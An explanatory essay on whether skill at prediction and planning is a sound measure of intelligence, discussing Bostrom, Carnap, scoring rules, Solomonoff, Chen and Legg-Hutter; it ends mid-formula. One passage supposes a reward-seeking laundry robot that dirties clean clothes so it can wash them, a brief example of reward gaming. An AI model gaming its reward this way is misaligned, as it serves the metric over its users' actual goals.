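# Whether the ability to predict and plan is a sound measure of intelligence

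## What the question asks and what a sound measure must do

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting what will happen and choosing actions that reach a goal. If they are right, a machine that does both better than any human is more intelligent than any human, and it makes sense to call it a "superintelligence". Others think intelligence also requires other abilities, such as learning new skills from little experience or judging which goals are worth pursuing, and some doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale.

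In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match. It planned by looking ahead through sequences of moves and replies, scoring the positions at the end of them, and playing the move with the best prospects. Chess programs have since become far better at this than any human player. Yet the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Did the match show that Deep Blue was intelligent, or only that it was good at chess?

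Someone who refuses to call Deep Blue intelligent may have either of two reasons. They may object to the definition, because they think "intelligence" doesn't mean planning, however good. Or they may accept that intelligence consists in planning generally and object to chess as a measure of it. A definition states what intelligence is, while a measure is a rule that ranks or scores systems by how much of it they have. Physicists define temperature by the motion of molecules and measure it with thermometers, and a faulty thermometer doesn't make the definition wrong. Similarly, a person can accept that intelligence is skill at prediction and planning and still reject every existing test of that skill. A psychologist might also find forecasting accuracy a useful indicator of intelligence without believing that intelligence consists in it.

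Neither complaint is about consciousness, since a system might predict and plan very well whether or not it has any experiences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who define intelligence as prediction combined with steering outcomes, also distinguish intelligence from consciousness.

### Prediction, planning and instrumental reasoning

Prediction here means assigning probabilities to what one will observe. A prediction is better the more probability it gave to what happened. If one forecaster gives rain a 90% chance and another gives it 60%, the first does better if it rains and worse if it stays dry. The event can also be in the past. A detective who assigns probabilities to what a search of the house will turn up is predicting, although the crime is over.

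Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a chosen goal. A system can predict without planning, as a weather model does, or plan with very little prediction. Deep Blue had little to predict because the rules of chess fix what each move does, and programs of its kind assume that the opponent will find the strongest reply. Planning outside games usually requires more prediction. Whoever organises a vaccination campaign has to estimate how many people will turn up and how many doses will spoil on the way, and a plan built on bad estimates fails even if its steps fit together well.

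Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about the means to a given end, without judging the end. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Such a system might reason faultlessly about boats, sieves and counting errors, and this instrumental reasoning would never require it to consider whether the sand is worth counting.

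### Superintelligence, and three senses of "intelligence"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1964, printed in 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The definition doesn't mention prediction or planning. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Good discusses the difficulty of estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred. He says we should expect such probabilities to be relevant to intelligence, because people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

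The name now usually used for the idea comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him as defining a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is a little looser than Good's wording, because "virtually all" allows for some gaps and someone must decide which domains are "of interest". Bostrom says the chess program Deep Fritz falls short because it is smart only at chess.

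Good and Bostrom both state what a system would have to beat. Neither formula states what intelligence is, and one could apply either of them without any opinion on what the various intellectual activities have in common. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, regards this as the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument. By his count Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" in three different ways:

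- **The human-task sense:** being able to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform. Fodor finds it on page 22 of the book.
- **The single-scale sense:** a measurable quantity along one dimension, a sort of general mental effectiveness (pages 70 and 76).
- **The prediction-and-planning sense:** skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general (page 107).

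The human-task sense uses humans as the standard. Fodor thinks it most naturally has many dimensions, because human abilities sometimes support one another, sometimes interfere with one another and sometimes are largely unrelated. The single-scale sense specifies no particular ability and is closest to IQ. The prediction-and-planning sense specifies particular abilities without referring to humans, but it does not obviously yield a single number.

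The human-task sense is partly Fodor's inference, because Bostrom defines superintelligence, not intelligence, on page 22. The inference is fair because, in another passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom looks ahead to machines with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board", and such machines would have to do what humans do.

The same two philosophers supply good evidence for the single-scale sense. Bostrom places the best AI of 2014 far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", and then describes a machine that reaches parity with a human, later with the whole of humanity, and finally goes far beyond. "Any reasonable metric" allows for several metrics, so long as they agree about this case. But this progression makes sense only if minds, and whole populations of minds, can be placed in some common order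 from less to more intelligent.

The prediction-and-planning sense is the easiest to confirm. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom writes that by "intelligence" he means "something like instrumental rationality—skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) reads the book the same way. On its reading, Bostrom means only efficiency and skill at reasoning from ends to means, not a value-laden kind of rationality. The 2012 definition is approximate ("something like"), and Bostrom gives it for use "here", in his defence of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He adds that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

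Bostrom does use Fodor's three senses of intelligence, though he holds each more loosely than Fodor's list suggests. Some of Fodor's further claims are less secure. He argues that the prediction-and-planning sense cannot be the same as the single-scale sense, if the latter resembles IQ, because IQ tests mostly exercise mathematical, spatial and verbal memory and reasoning. But a score can track a skill that no test item exercises directly, so we need evidence to settle whether IQ scores track skill at planning. Fodor also treats prediction and planning as just one among many human cognitive abilities. Bostrom's "in general" suggests a much wider reading, on which a person who sets out to cure a disease or win over a jury is also planning. The wider one reads "planning", the closer this sense comes to the human-task sense. Fodor's larger charge, that the case for AI risk depends on switching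 between the senses, is a separate matter.

### Carnap's four requirements

Rudolf Carnap, a leading twentieth-century philosopher of science, faced much the same confusion over the word "probability", as Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Scholars were attacking one another's definitions, and Carnap looked instead at what each of them was trying to define. He found that they were using one word for both how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run. No broader concept covered both, so anyone who failed to say which they meant was bound to run into trouble.

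Carnap's general remedy was "explication", which he set out most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The first step is to clarify, with examples and informal explanation, which everyday use of a word is meant. The second is to propose a more exact concept to replace it. Because the old concept was inexact, the new one cannot be correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory, and Carnap gave four requirements for judging it.

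Carnap's own example was "fish". In everyday speech the word once covered roughly anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes whales. The new concept meets his requirement of **similarity** because it can be used in most of the cases where people had used the old one. Carnap expressly permitted "considerable differences" between old and new concepts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he allowed changes even to clear-cut cases if the new concept was enough of an improvement in other ways.

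Zoologists gained **fruitfulness**, which for Carnap meant usefulness in stating general laws. They can say much more about all members of *Piscis* than about everything that swims in the sea. Carnap thought that concepts tend to become more fruitful as they move from classifying things ("warm") to comparing them ("warmer than") to measuring them ("25 degrees"). But a numerical concept can still be unfruitful. Chen reports that Carnap knew of cases in which psychologists defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, then dropped it because they found no laws connecting it with anything else.

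**Exactness** requires rules of use clear enough for the concept to fit into a system of other scientific concepts. Chen applies this requirement to the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of intelligence as the ability to understand and learn well and to form reasoned judgments. The definition falls short because "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes **simplicity** as subordinate to the other three requirements, and in practice it decides between concepts that are otherwise about equally good.

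All four are matters of degree, and they conflict with each other. Another of Chen's examples defines intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. That definition is simple and exact, but nobody would accept it, because nobody uses the word that way.

This changes what counts as a good objection. Suppose a critic points out that, if intelligence is skill at prediction, then some dull forecasting program is intelligent. This departure from ordinary usage counts against the definition but does not refute it, and the defender must show what we gain from the new concept. Astronomers accepted a similar trade-off in 2006, when they adopted an exact definition of "planet" that kept eight of the nine familiar planets and dropped Pluto.

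The philosopher Peter Strawson distrusted this whole procedure, writing that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject" rather than to solve a philosophical problem about it. Carnap replied that many such problems come from vague language and disappear once the language is precise. His reply works better for some words than for others. It made little difference whether sailors went on calling whales fish. But if a company defines intelligence as forecasting accuracy, breaks the record for accuracy and announces a superintelligence, the public will take the word in its everyday sense, with all its implications. Similarity to the everyday concept therefore deserves more weight for "intelligence" than it did for "fish". Chen asks for something close to this when he wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two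 machines.

### Validity

A measure must also be valid, which means that it measures what its users say it measures. Consistency is not enough, because a tape measure around the skull gives the same figure every time without showing how intelligent the person is. Validity is harder to check for intelligence because nobody can observe the trait directly and compare it with the score. Psychologists instead check whether the scores change as they would if the test measured intelligence. The scores should rise and fall with other signs of intelligence and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. Psychologists call this construct validity.

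Good expected that a chess machine would sometimes beat a grandmaster merely with a memorised opening trap, and he called such a win "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game. With 1,440 essentially different starting positions, memorised openings would be of little use, but the general principles of chess would still apply. The result would then be better evidence of the ability that people had wanted chess to test.

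The psychologist Edwin Boring avoided the problem by defining measurable intelligence as what intelligence tests test, at least until further research allows a better definition. Under this definition, such tests can never mismeasure intelligence, but there is good reason to think that IQ tests sometimes do. Average scores have risen from one generation to the next, by between 5 and 25 points in the figures Chen gives, and many scholars do not believe that people have grown more intelligent at anything like that rate.

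A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that the puzzle-solving in IQ tests may go along with some broader set of capacities in humans, but at best that is true of one species. Chen adds two reasons to expect the link not to hold in machines. Engineers can build a system solely to solve IQ problems, and have done so. A system might also outscore another because its training data included material from the test, even if the other was better at everything else. Chen's condition for a good measure is that, other things being equal, whoever does better on the test should also be likely to do better in similar real-world situations.

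Tests of prediction and planning have to meet the same condition. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the construct validity of intelligence measures not centred on humans as a research topic, and asks whether there could be agents that are good at predicting economies but not astronomical events. If so, an excellent record of forecasting inflation and employment would be a valid measure of skill at economic forecasting but would reveal little about skill at prediction in general. Similarly, Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was decent evidence about planning in chess. Treating it as a measure of planning in general would imply that Deep Blue could also out-plan Kasparov outside chess, where Deep Blue could not plan at all.

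## The view that intelligence is accurate prediction

Because planning usually depends on prediction, some researchers treat prediction as the core of intelligence. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers that included Mikael Henaff and Yann LeCun wrote that "the essence of intelligence is the ability to predict". Others agree, but *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) notes that the meaning of the claim is unsettled. It might mean only that everything else an intelligent system does depends on prediction, which would not define intelligence. Or it might define intelligence as predicting well, in which case a machine that predicts better than any human is more intelligent than any human, whatever else it can't do.

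### How to score a prediction

If intelligence is accurate prediction, we need a rule for deciding which predictions are more accurate. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why we can't simply score forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened.

Suppose a forecaster knows that rain is 80% likely. If she answers "80%", she scores 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she answers "100%", she scores 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.80. (The web page gives 0.64 for the honest answer because it omits the second term, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion.) So the rule rewards overconfidence, and a machine trained on it would learn to claim certainty about whatever looked most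 likely.

Paying the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive. The logarithm of 1 is zero and the logarithm of anything smaller is negative, so the best possible score is zero, for being certain and right. These are the averages for different answers when the true chance is 80%:

| Answer | Paid the probability | Paid its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.500 |
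| 90% | 0.74 | −0.545 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The last entry is infinite because a single dry day is scored as the logarithm of zero. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and answers q expects a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

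Other rules are proper too, including one that penalises the square of the error. Unlike them, the logarithmic rule gives the same total however the questions are divided up. Suppose someone gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8 and, if the sky is blue, gives dry ground 0.9. Their probability for both is then 0.72. If both happen, they score −0.223 and −0.105 on the separate questions, or −0.329 on the combined one, which is the same total apart from rounding.

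Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one can score predictions objectively. They add that two minds with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to predict. This is right for a fixed list of questions, but a scoring rule doesn't determine which questions belong on the list. A forecaster in a desert can say "dry" every day and get a nearly perfect score, so comparisons are fair only between forecasters who faced the same questions. The rule also doesn't weight questions by importance. Giving a probability of one half to the true colour of the wallpaper lowers the score exactly as much as giving one half to a gas leak that turns out to be real.

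### Prediction as compression

The logarithmic score also measures how well a predictor could compress data. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the best code for a message with probability p is about −log₂ p binary digits, or bits, long. A message with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability one eighth takes three. If a sender and a receiver run the same predictor, the sender can use short codes for whatever the predictor rates as likely and long codes for the rest. Suppose a text uses only 26 letters and a space. If the predictor rates all 27 characters as equally likely, each takes log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75. A predictor that always gave the right character a probability of one half would need one bit per character, about a fifth as much.

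The connection between prediction and compression makes the definition more attractive, because compressing data well requires finding regularities in it. One could store a century of planetary positions as an enormous table, or store the laws of motion and the starting positions and recompute the table when needed. The second file is far shorter, and it contains what most people would regard as the intelligent part of astronomy.

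In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this into a general theory of prediction. His ideal predictor uses every computer program whose output begins with the observations so far. It weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It then gives each possible next observation a probability in proportion to the total weight of the programs that output it next. After 0101010101, the short program "repeat 01" outweighs the longer ones that print those ten digits and then do something else, so the predictor gives 0 a high probability. If the data come from a process that a computer could simulate, the predictions converge on the true probabilities, and their total expected error stays below a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program for that process.

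On this view, Solomonoff's predictor is about as close as anyone has come to describing perfect intelligence, because it can learn to predict anything with a computable pattern without prior knowledge of the subject. No machine could run it, because it would have to work out what every program eventually prints, and there is no general method for doing that. It also has no rule for choosing actions. Marcus Hutter later added one in his AIXI model.

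### Prediction in the brain

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience, came to a similar view by thinking about the brain. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he proposed that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores sequences of patterns. When a familiar sequence begins again, the neocortex recalls the rest as a prediction. People rarely notice these predictions until one fails. If someone moved your doorknob a few centimetres while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you had never thought about its position. Hawkins called this the memory-prediction framework. He held that understanding consists of such predictions rather than behaviour, since someone lying in the dark and thinking is still intelligent.

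A broader theory, predictive processing, also applies the idea to perception and action. Pain and Mann (2024) describe it as a new and ambitious theory that treats the brain as a sophisticated system for testing hypotheses. In this theory, the brain uses models of the world to predict sensory input and updates them when the input differs from the prediction.

In the usual version, the brain does this in layers. Higher layers keep track of large, slow things, such as which room you are in, and send predictions down to layers that deal with small, fast ones, such as edges and movements. The lower layers send back only the errors in those predictions. How much an error changes the model depends on its precision, a measure of reliability equal to one divided by the variance. Suppose you expect a cup to be 40 centimetres away, but it looks 50 centimetres away. If your eyes are four times as precise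 as your expectation, your estimate moves four fifths of the way, to 48. In thick fog, your eyes might be only a quarter as precise as your expectation, and your estimate would move one fifth of the way, to 42.

The other way to remove an error is to act. In an example of Chen's, you expect the walk to school to take 30 minutes, but after 20 you are only halfway. You could revise your prediction and accept that you will be late, or you could run and make the original prediction come true. Karl Friston extends this idea to all living things with his free-energy principle, which holds that they survive by keeping their long-run surprise low. He defines "surprise" as the negative logarithm of the probability of what they observe, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed.

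Some evidence supports parts of this picture. When something unexpected interrupts a regular series of sounds, for example, the brain produces a measurable electrical response called mismatch negativity. But even if predictive processing were entirely correct, it would explain how human brains manage to be intelligent without showing that intelligence is prediction. Hearts pump by contracting, yet a mechanical pump that spins is still a pump. Chen recognises this gap when he calls prediction an "implementation-level" definition, one that explains how people do the things that other definitions mention. He also cites David Gamez's observation that many IQ questions involve finding the next item in a series of numbers or shapes. This is a reason to expect good predictors to do well on IQ tests, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are the same.

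### Tjøstheim and Stephens's definition

In 2022 Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University proposed a definition of intelligence for animals in general, in which intelligence can be approximated as accurate prediction. They describe general intelligence as the ability to strip away the details of one context, spot patterns and carry accurate predictions over to another context, together with the ability to transform and compare things in the mind.

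Part of the argument for this view is that an animal needs prediction because the world changes while it senses, decides and moves. Anti-aircraft gunners have to aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives. Similarly, a lion has to run towards where an antelope will be, or it will tire before it catches anything. Prediction also saves energy, since trying something out in the head usually takes less than trying it with the body. Natural selection should therefore favour accurate predictors wherever conditions change quickly and food is hard to get.

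This is a good argument that prediction is useful, but a useful ability isn't necessarily intelligence. Good eyesight is useful to a lion too. Tjøstheim and Stephens claim only that equating intelligence with accurate prediction is an approximation. They say that self-control, motivation, creativity and practical skill contribute to intelligent behaviour but aren't part of predictive ability.

Tjøstheim and Stephens base their distinction between intelligence and general intelligence partly on a study of finches. Town-dwelling birds did better than country-dwelling ones at solving problems and at "reversal learning", dropping a learned rule when the rewards change. Tjøstheim and Stephens regard both groups as intelligent because both predict their own surroundings successfully. They consider the town birds' intelligence more general because streets and buildings keep changing, so the birds'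 predictions have to work in more kinds of places. The finding fits the theory but tests it only indirectly, because nobody measured how accurately the finches predicted anything. One could just as easily describe the town birds as better learners.

*Portia* is a small jumping spider that hunts other spiders. Tjøstheim and Stephens judge it highly intelligent for a spider but not very general. It plucks at its prey's web in different rhythms until one works. In one experiment, almost all the spiders took the correct one of two paths to a lure they had seen from their starting point, though they could no longer see it when they had to choose. But *Portia* seems to learn very little.

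Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, revised the account to treat intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, in which an organism reduces its uncertainty so that it can keep itself going as its surroundings change. The shorter *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control*, published the same year, states that "prediction alone is not sufficient" and makes the accuracy of a prediction depend on its usefulness for action. For example, a tick lets go of its plant when it smells a passing mammal, and if it misses, it has to spend energy climbing back. It needs to be right about whether it will land on the mammal, but it can be wrong about nearly everything else in the meadow.

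The revision also adds "re-concretisation", which means filling in an abstract solution with the details of a new situation. A crow that hides food under leaves in a forest must find some other cover when it moves to a riverbank. According to *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control*, AI systems are bad at this because they learn from fixed data and don't interact continuously with a changing environment. It cites the image classifier AlexNet, which appeared to detect animals but was relying on the blurred backgrounds typical of animal photographs. This objection concerns how engineers have built particular systems, and it might not apply to a machine that learned by acting in the world.

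Tying accuracy to usefulness separates predictions about the wallpaper from predictions about the gas leak, since only the leak matters to the person in the room. But we can no longer grade a prediction just by comparing it with what happened. We also have to know what the person or animal using it needs, which the 2022 definition didn't require. For example, a forecast of the tides may be excellent for a wading bird but worthless for an owl.

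### The dark room

If intelligence means avoiding surprise, the intelligent choice seems to be to stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected would happen. Critics have raised this "dark room problem" against Friston's free-energy principle, and Chen uses it against definitions of intelligence as maximising an internal reward. He thinks any machine built to seek such a reward may find a similar way to get it without acting intelligently. A laundry robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes, for example, might start dirtying clean ones so that it can wash them.

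As an objection to measuring intelligence by prediction, this has a fairly simple answer, which is that we should compare people only on the same questions. The person in the dark room scores very well because the questions are easy, as they are for the forecaster in the desert. The definition also doesn't imply that intelligent beings want to score well, just as measuring strength by the weight someone can lift doesn't imply that strong people look for light things to lift.

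The problem is more serious for the free-energy principle, because Friston wants to explain why organisms do anything at all. Chen says evolution may have driven humans out of dark rooms because leaving helped them survive, but he adds that we don't know whether this is correct. A more specific reply, from predictive processing, treats the body's normal temperature and energy levels as predictions that the organism works to fulfil. An animal that stays in the dark room gets hungry, so its condition moves further from the one its body "predicts", and eventually the least surprising thing to do is to go out and eat.

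This explains why the animal leaves the room, but only by changing what "prediction" means. A hungry animal in an empty room has excellent evidence that it will stay hungry, and a good forecaster in its position would predict that. If its body instead "predicts" a full stomach, and keeps doing so regardless of the evidence, the prediction functions as a goal.

Another possible reply is that leaving the room would make the animal a better predictor in the long run. If Anyone Builds It makes the related point that good prediction often requires experiments, which require planning. But a creature will explore or experiment only if it has a goal, whether that is to answer the questions it will face later or to get something else that the answers would help it get.

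### Knowing what will happen and using it

Two people correctly expect rain, and only one of them takes an umbrella. If intelligence is accurate prediction, Chen objects, they are equally intelligent, and so far as their predictions go a weather-forecasting system may be more intelligent than either. He comes to this objection after assessing six definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four requirements. He gives no numerical scores, but his verdicts come to roughly this:

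| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests test | Weak: leaves out infants and animals | Good | High for people, doubtful for AI | Poor |
| Solving complex problems | Mixed: a narrow specialist can score highly | Poor: "complex" is vague | Mixed: hard to test the very able | Excellent |
| Maximising reward | Weak: favours greed or a dark room | Mixed: "reward" differs for people and AI | Weak: no common scale of reward | Excellent |
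| Adapting to environments | Weak: lets in bacteria, neglects foresight | Can be high | Limited: too many environments to test | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Weak: children might outrank adults | Mixed: people and AI learn differently | Satisfactory | Weaker |
| Predicting accurately | Mixed: leaves out use and creativity | Mixed: people and AI predict differently | High | Excellent |

Some of Chen's verdicts are open to dispute. He rates prediction as highly fruitful partly because a system that predicts well in a test should predict well in similar real situations. Yet he marks down problem-solving, citing a bank's AI that does very well on loan applicants like those in its training data, Japanese men between 25 and 40, but little better than guessing on a 50-year-old American. Deciding who will repay a loan is also a prediction, so if poor performance on unfamiliar cases counts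 against defining intelligence as problem-solving, it should count against defining it as prediction too.

Chen's own proposal is the "extended predictive hypothesis", which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The prediction may be spontaneous, as when someone works out the consequences of a plan, or reactive, as when they jump out of the way of a truck. He calls the second half of the definition "gainability", which consists of thinking up possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be. The benefit must come from the prediction, so a lucky guess about what to do doesn't count. It needn't be selfish, since someone who works hard for their family can benefit in Chen's sense if they value their family's welfare.

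Chen illustrates gainability with a version of Aristotle's story about the philosopher Thales. Two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil for now, expecting the price to fall. The other reserves the olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their forecasts are equally good, but Chen judges the second person more intelligent.

Someone who holds that intelligence is just prediction can answer the umbrella case quite well. Perhaps the person without one likes the rain or was too lazy to go back for it, and neither makes them stupid. The olive presses are harder to explain away. The defender could correctly say that the second person made an extra prediction, namely that reserving the presses would pay, but she had to think of the presses first. A perfect predictor could tell you what would happen if you did any particular thing. This would be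 enough to choose between thirty legal moves in chess, but someone writing a novel or setting up a business has far too many possible actions to ask about one at a time, and must first come up with the few worth asking about.

Chen has added something that prediction lacks, but he has also changed the view. He says that someone who predicts poorly may still be highly intelligent if they are good enough at thinking of things to do, which the original definition rules out. Planning consists mostly of thinking of possible actions and judging where they lead. Deep Blue did both within chess, and Chen's example of judging states is the way chess programs evaluate positions. Chen nevertheless denies that today's goal-specific AI systems have enough spontaneous prediction or gainability to count as intelligent. This is consistent only if "benefit" means more than progress towards a goal that a programmer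 has chosen.

The change also makes intelligence harder to measure. To test a laundry robot, Chen would ask it when the clothes should go out and come in, then check how wet they ended up. That produces two scores, and he gives no rule for combining them. If one robot forecasts the weather better and another ends up with drier clothes, we can't tell from the extended definition which is more intelligent. The second robot might just have faster arms. Chen rejects problem-solving as a definition partly because a man inside a powerful robot would solve more problems without being any cleverer, but that man would also get more benefit from his predictions. To fix this, Chen would run the tests in a simulation where everyone has the same physical abilities. The testers would still have to decide what counts as a benefit before comparing anyone, whereas they can score a forecast by waiting to see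 what happens.

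## The view that intelligence is prediction joined to planning

Chen's definition leaves the testers to decide what counts as a benefit. One way to avoid this is to judge an agent's actions by its own goal. Intelligence is then skill at predicting what will happen and finding actions that achieve that goal, whatever it is. Nick Bostrom uses a definition of this kind, and so do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a very similar one into a formula.

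### Bostrom's instrumental definition

Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as skill at instrumental reasoning, and he deliberately requires less of an intelligent agent than some philosophers require of a rational one. He illustrates the difference with a character from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

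Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be very intelligent. He might, for instance, forecast exactly how much each dental procedure will hurt and be very good at arranging to have his appointments on Tuesdays.

Bostrom chooses this concept because he considers it the most relevant one for working out what different systems would do. A system can fall short of every standard of prudence and morality and still have a large effect on the world. In Carnap's terms, Bostrom is appealing to the concept's fruitfulness. That is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't show that people ordinarily mean instrumental skill by "intelligence". The choice also suits his orthogonality thesis, since a definition that ignores the choice of goals allows intelligence to be combined with almost any goal.

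### Predicting and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by two kinds of work, predicting the world and "steering" it, which means planning and acting to bring about chosen outcomes. On the book's website, they compare the word "intelligence" with the word "engine". A rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but they are all engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, they think anything that does the work of predicting and steering is intelligent, whatever is inside it.

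The analogy is a good reason to define intelligence by the work it does, without requiring that a machine resemble a brain. But it doesn't establish what that work is. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills quickly could use the same analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument for choosing prediction and steering, and they look for it in the differences between the two and in some mathematics.

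Proponents of this view begin by arguing that good predictors tend to agree. Suppose engineers use quite different methods to train several AI systems to predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any system that becomes good at this will predict a blue, grey or dark sky.

Two excellent planners may do opposite things, because a plan depends on a goal and nothing in the world determines what that goal must be. Generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, can be equally skilled. Or suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob likes pineapple and hates pepperoni. If they both end up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has planned well and Alice has planned badly.

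Yudkowsky and Soares use this contrast to argue that making an AI more capable will correct its predictions without correcting its goals. The contrast also matters for measurement because, unlike a forecast, a plan can't be graded without knowing what the planner wants. A chess program that gets checkmated in five moves may have planned badly, or it may have been trying to lose and planned well.

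This would make general skill at planning impossible to measure if planners with different goals had nothing in common, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they do have things in common. An instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will want to go, and some strategies may be good for almost any goal.

Prediction and planning also overlap in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that good prediction takes planning. A physicist building an experiment, for example, may discover halfway through that she needs stronger magnets and have to change course. Even deciding which thoughts to think, and in what order, is a kind of planning. A test of difficult forecasting is therefore partly a test of planning, so we can't measure a system's intelligence by treating the two as independent skills and adding up the scores. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no formula for combining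 them.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never go in a circle. Suppose also that small enough changes in the odds never reverse a clear preference, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. Then we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

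An agent that breaks these conditions can waste resources. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and be willing to pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. If they start with tea, they will pay to swap it for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again, which leaves them three pence poorer with the drink they started with.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the theorem to mean, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. They illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides they were sour. A rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing, and the fox refuses. If he wanted the grapes, he should have paid, and if he didn't, he wasted energy by jumping. He has let his failure to reach the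 grapes distort his prediction of how they taste. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any mind doing a difficult task very effectively must, at least implicitly, be doing both belief-like and preference-like work.

This conclusion is plausible, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports only part of it. The theorem assumes gambles with known odds, so it doesn't explain where an agent's probabilities come from. A later theorem, published by Leonard Savage in 1954, derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, which is closer to what the argument requires. Neither theorem implies that the agent has separate parts for predicting and planning, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that real AI systems may have no such division.

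The bigger limitation for measuring intelligence is that the theorem is about consistency rather than skill. A creature that wants only to stay where it is can satisfy every condition by sitting still. A doctor can have perfectly consistent preferences about her patients' health and never think of a treatment that works. Utilities also don't give us a common scale for comparing agents. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities or multiplying them all by 5 leaves its preferences unchanged. If one agent achieves a utility of 80 and another 40, we can't infer that the first did better.

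### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically, and gave every agent the same kind of goal so that all agents could be measured on a common scale.

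In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess with fair coins is always one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

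The reward works like treats in dog training. A tester can't explain the task to every possible machine, so the machine has to learn which actions bring reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the rewarded task can be anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

The formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

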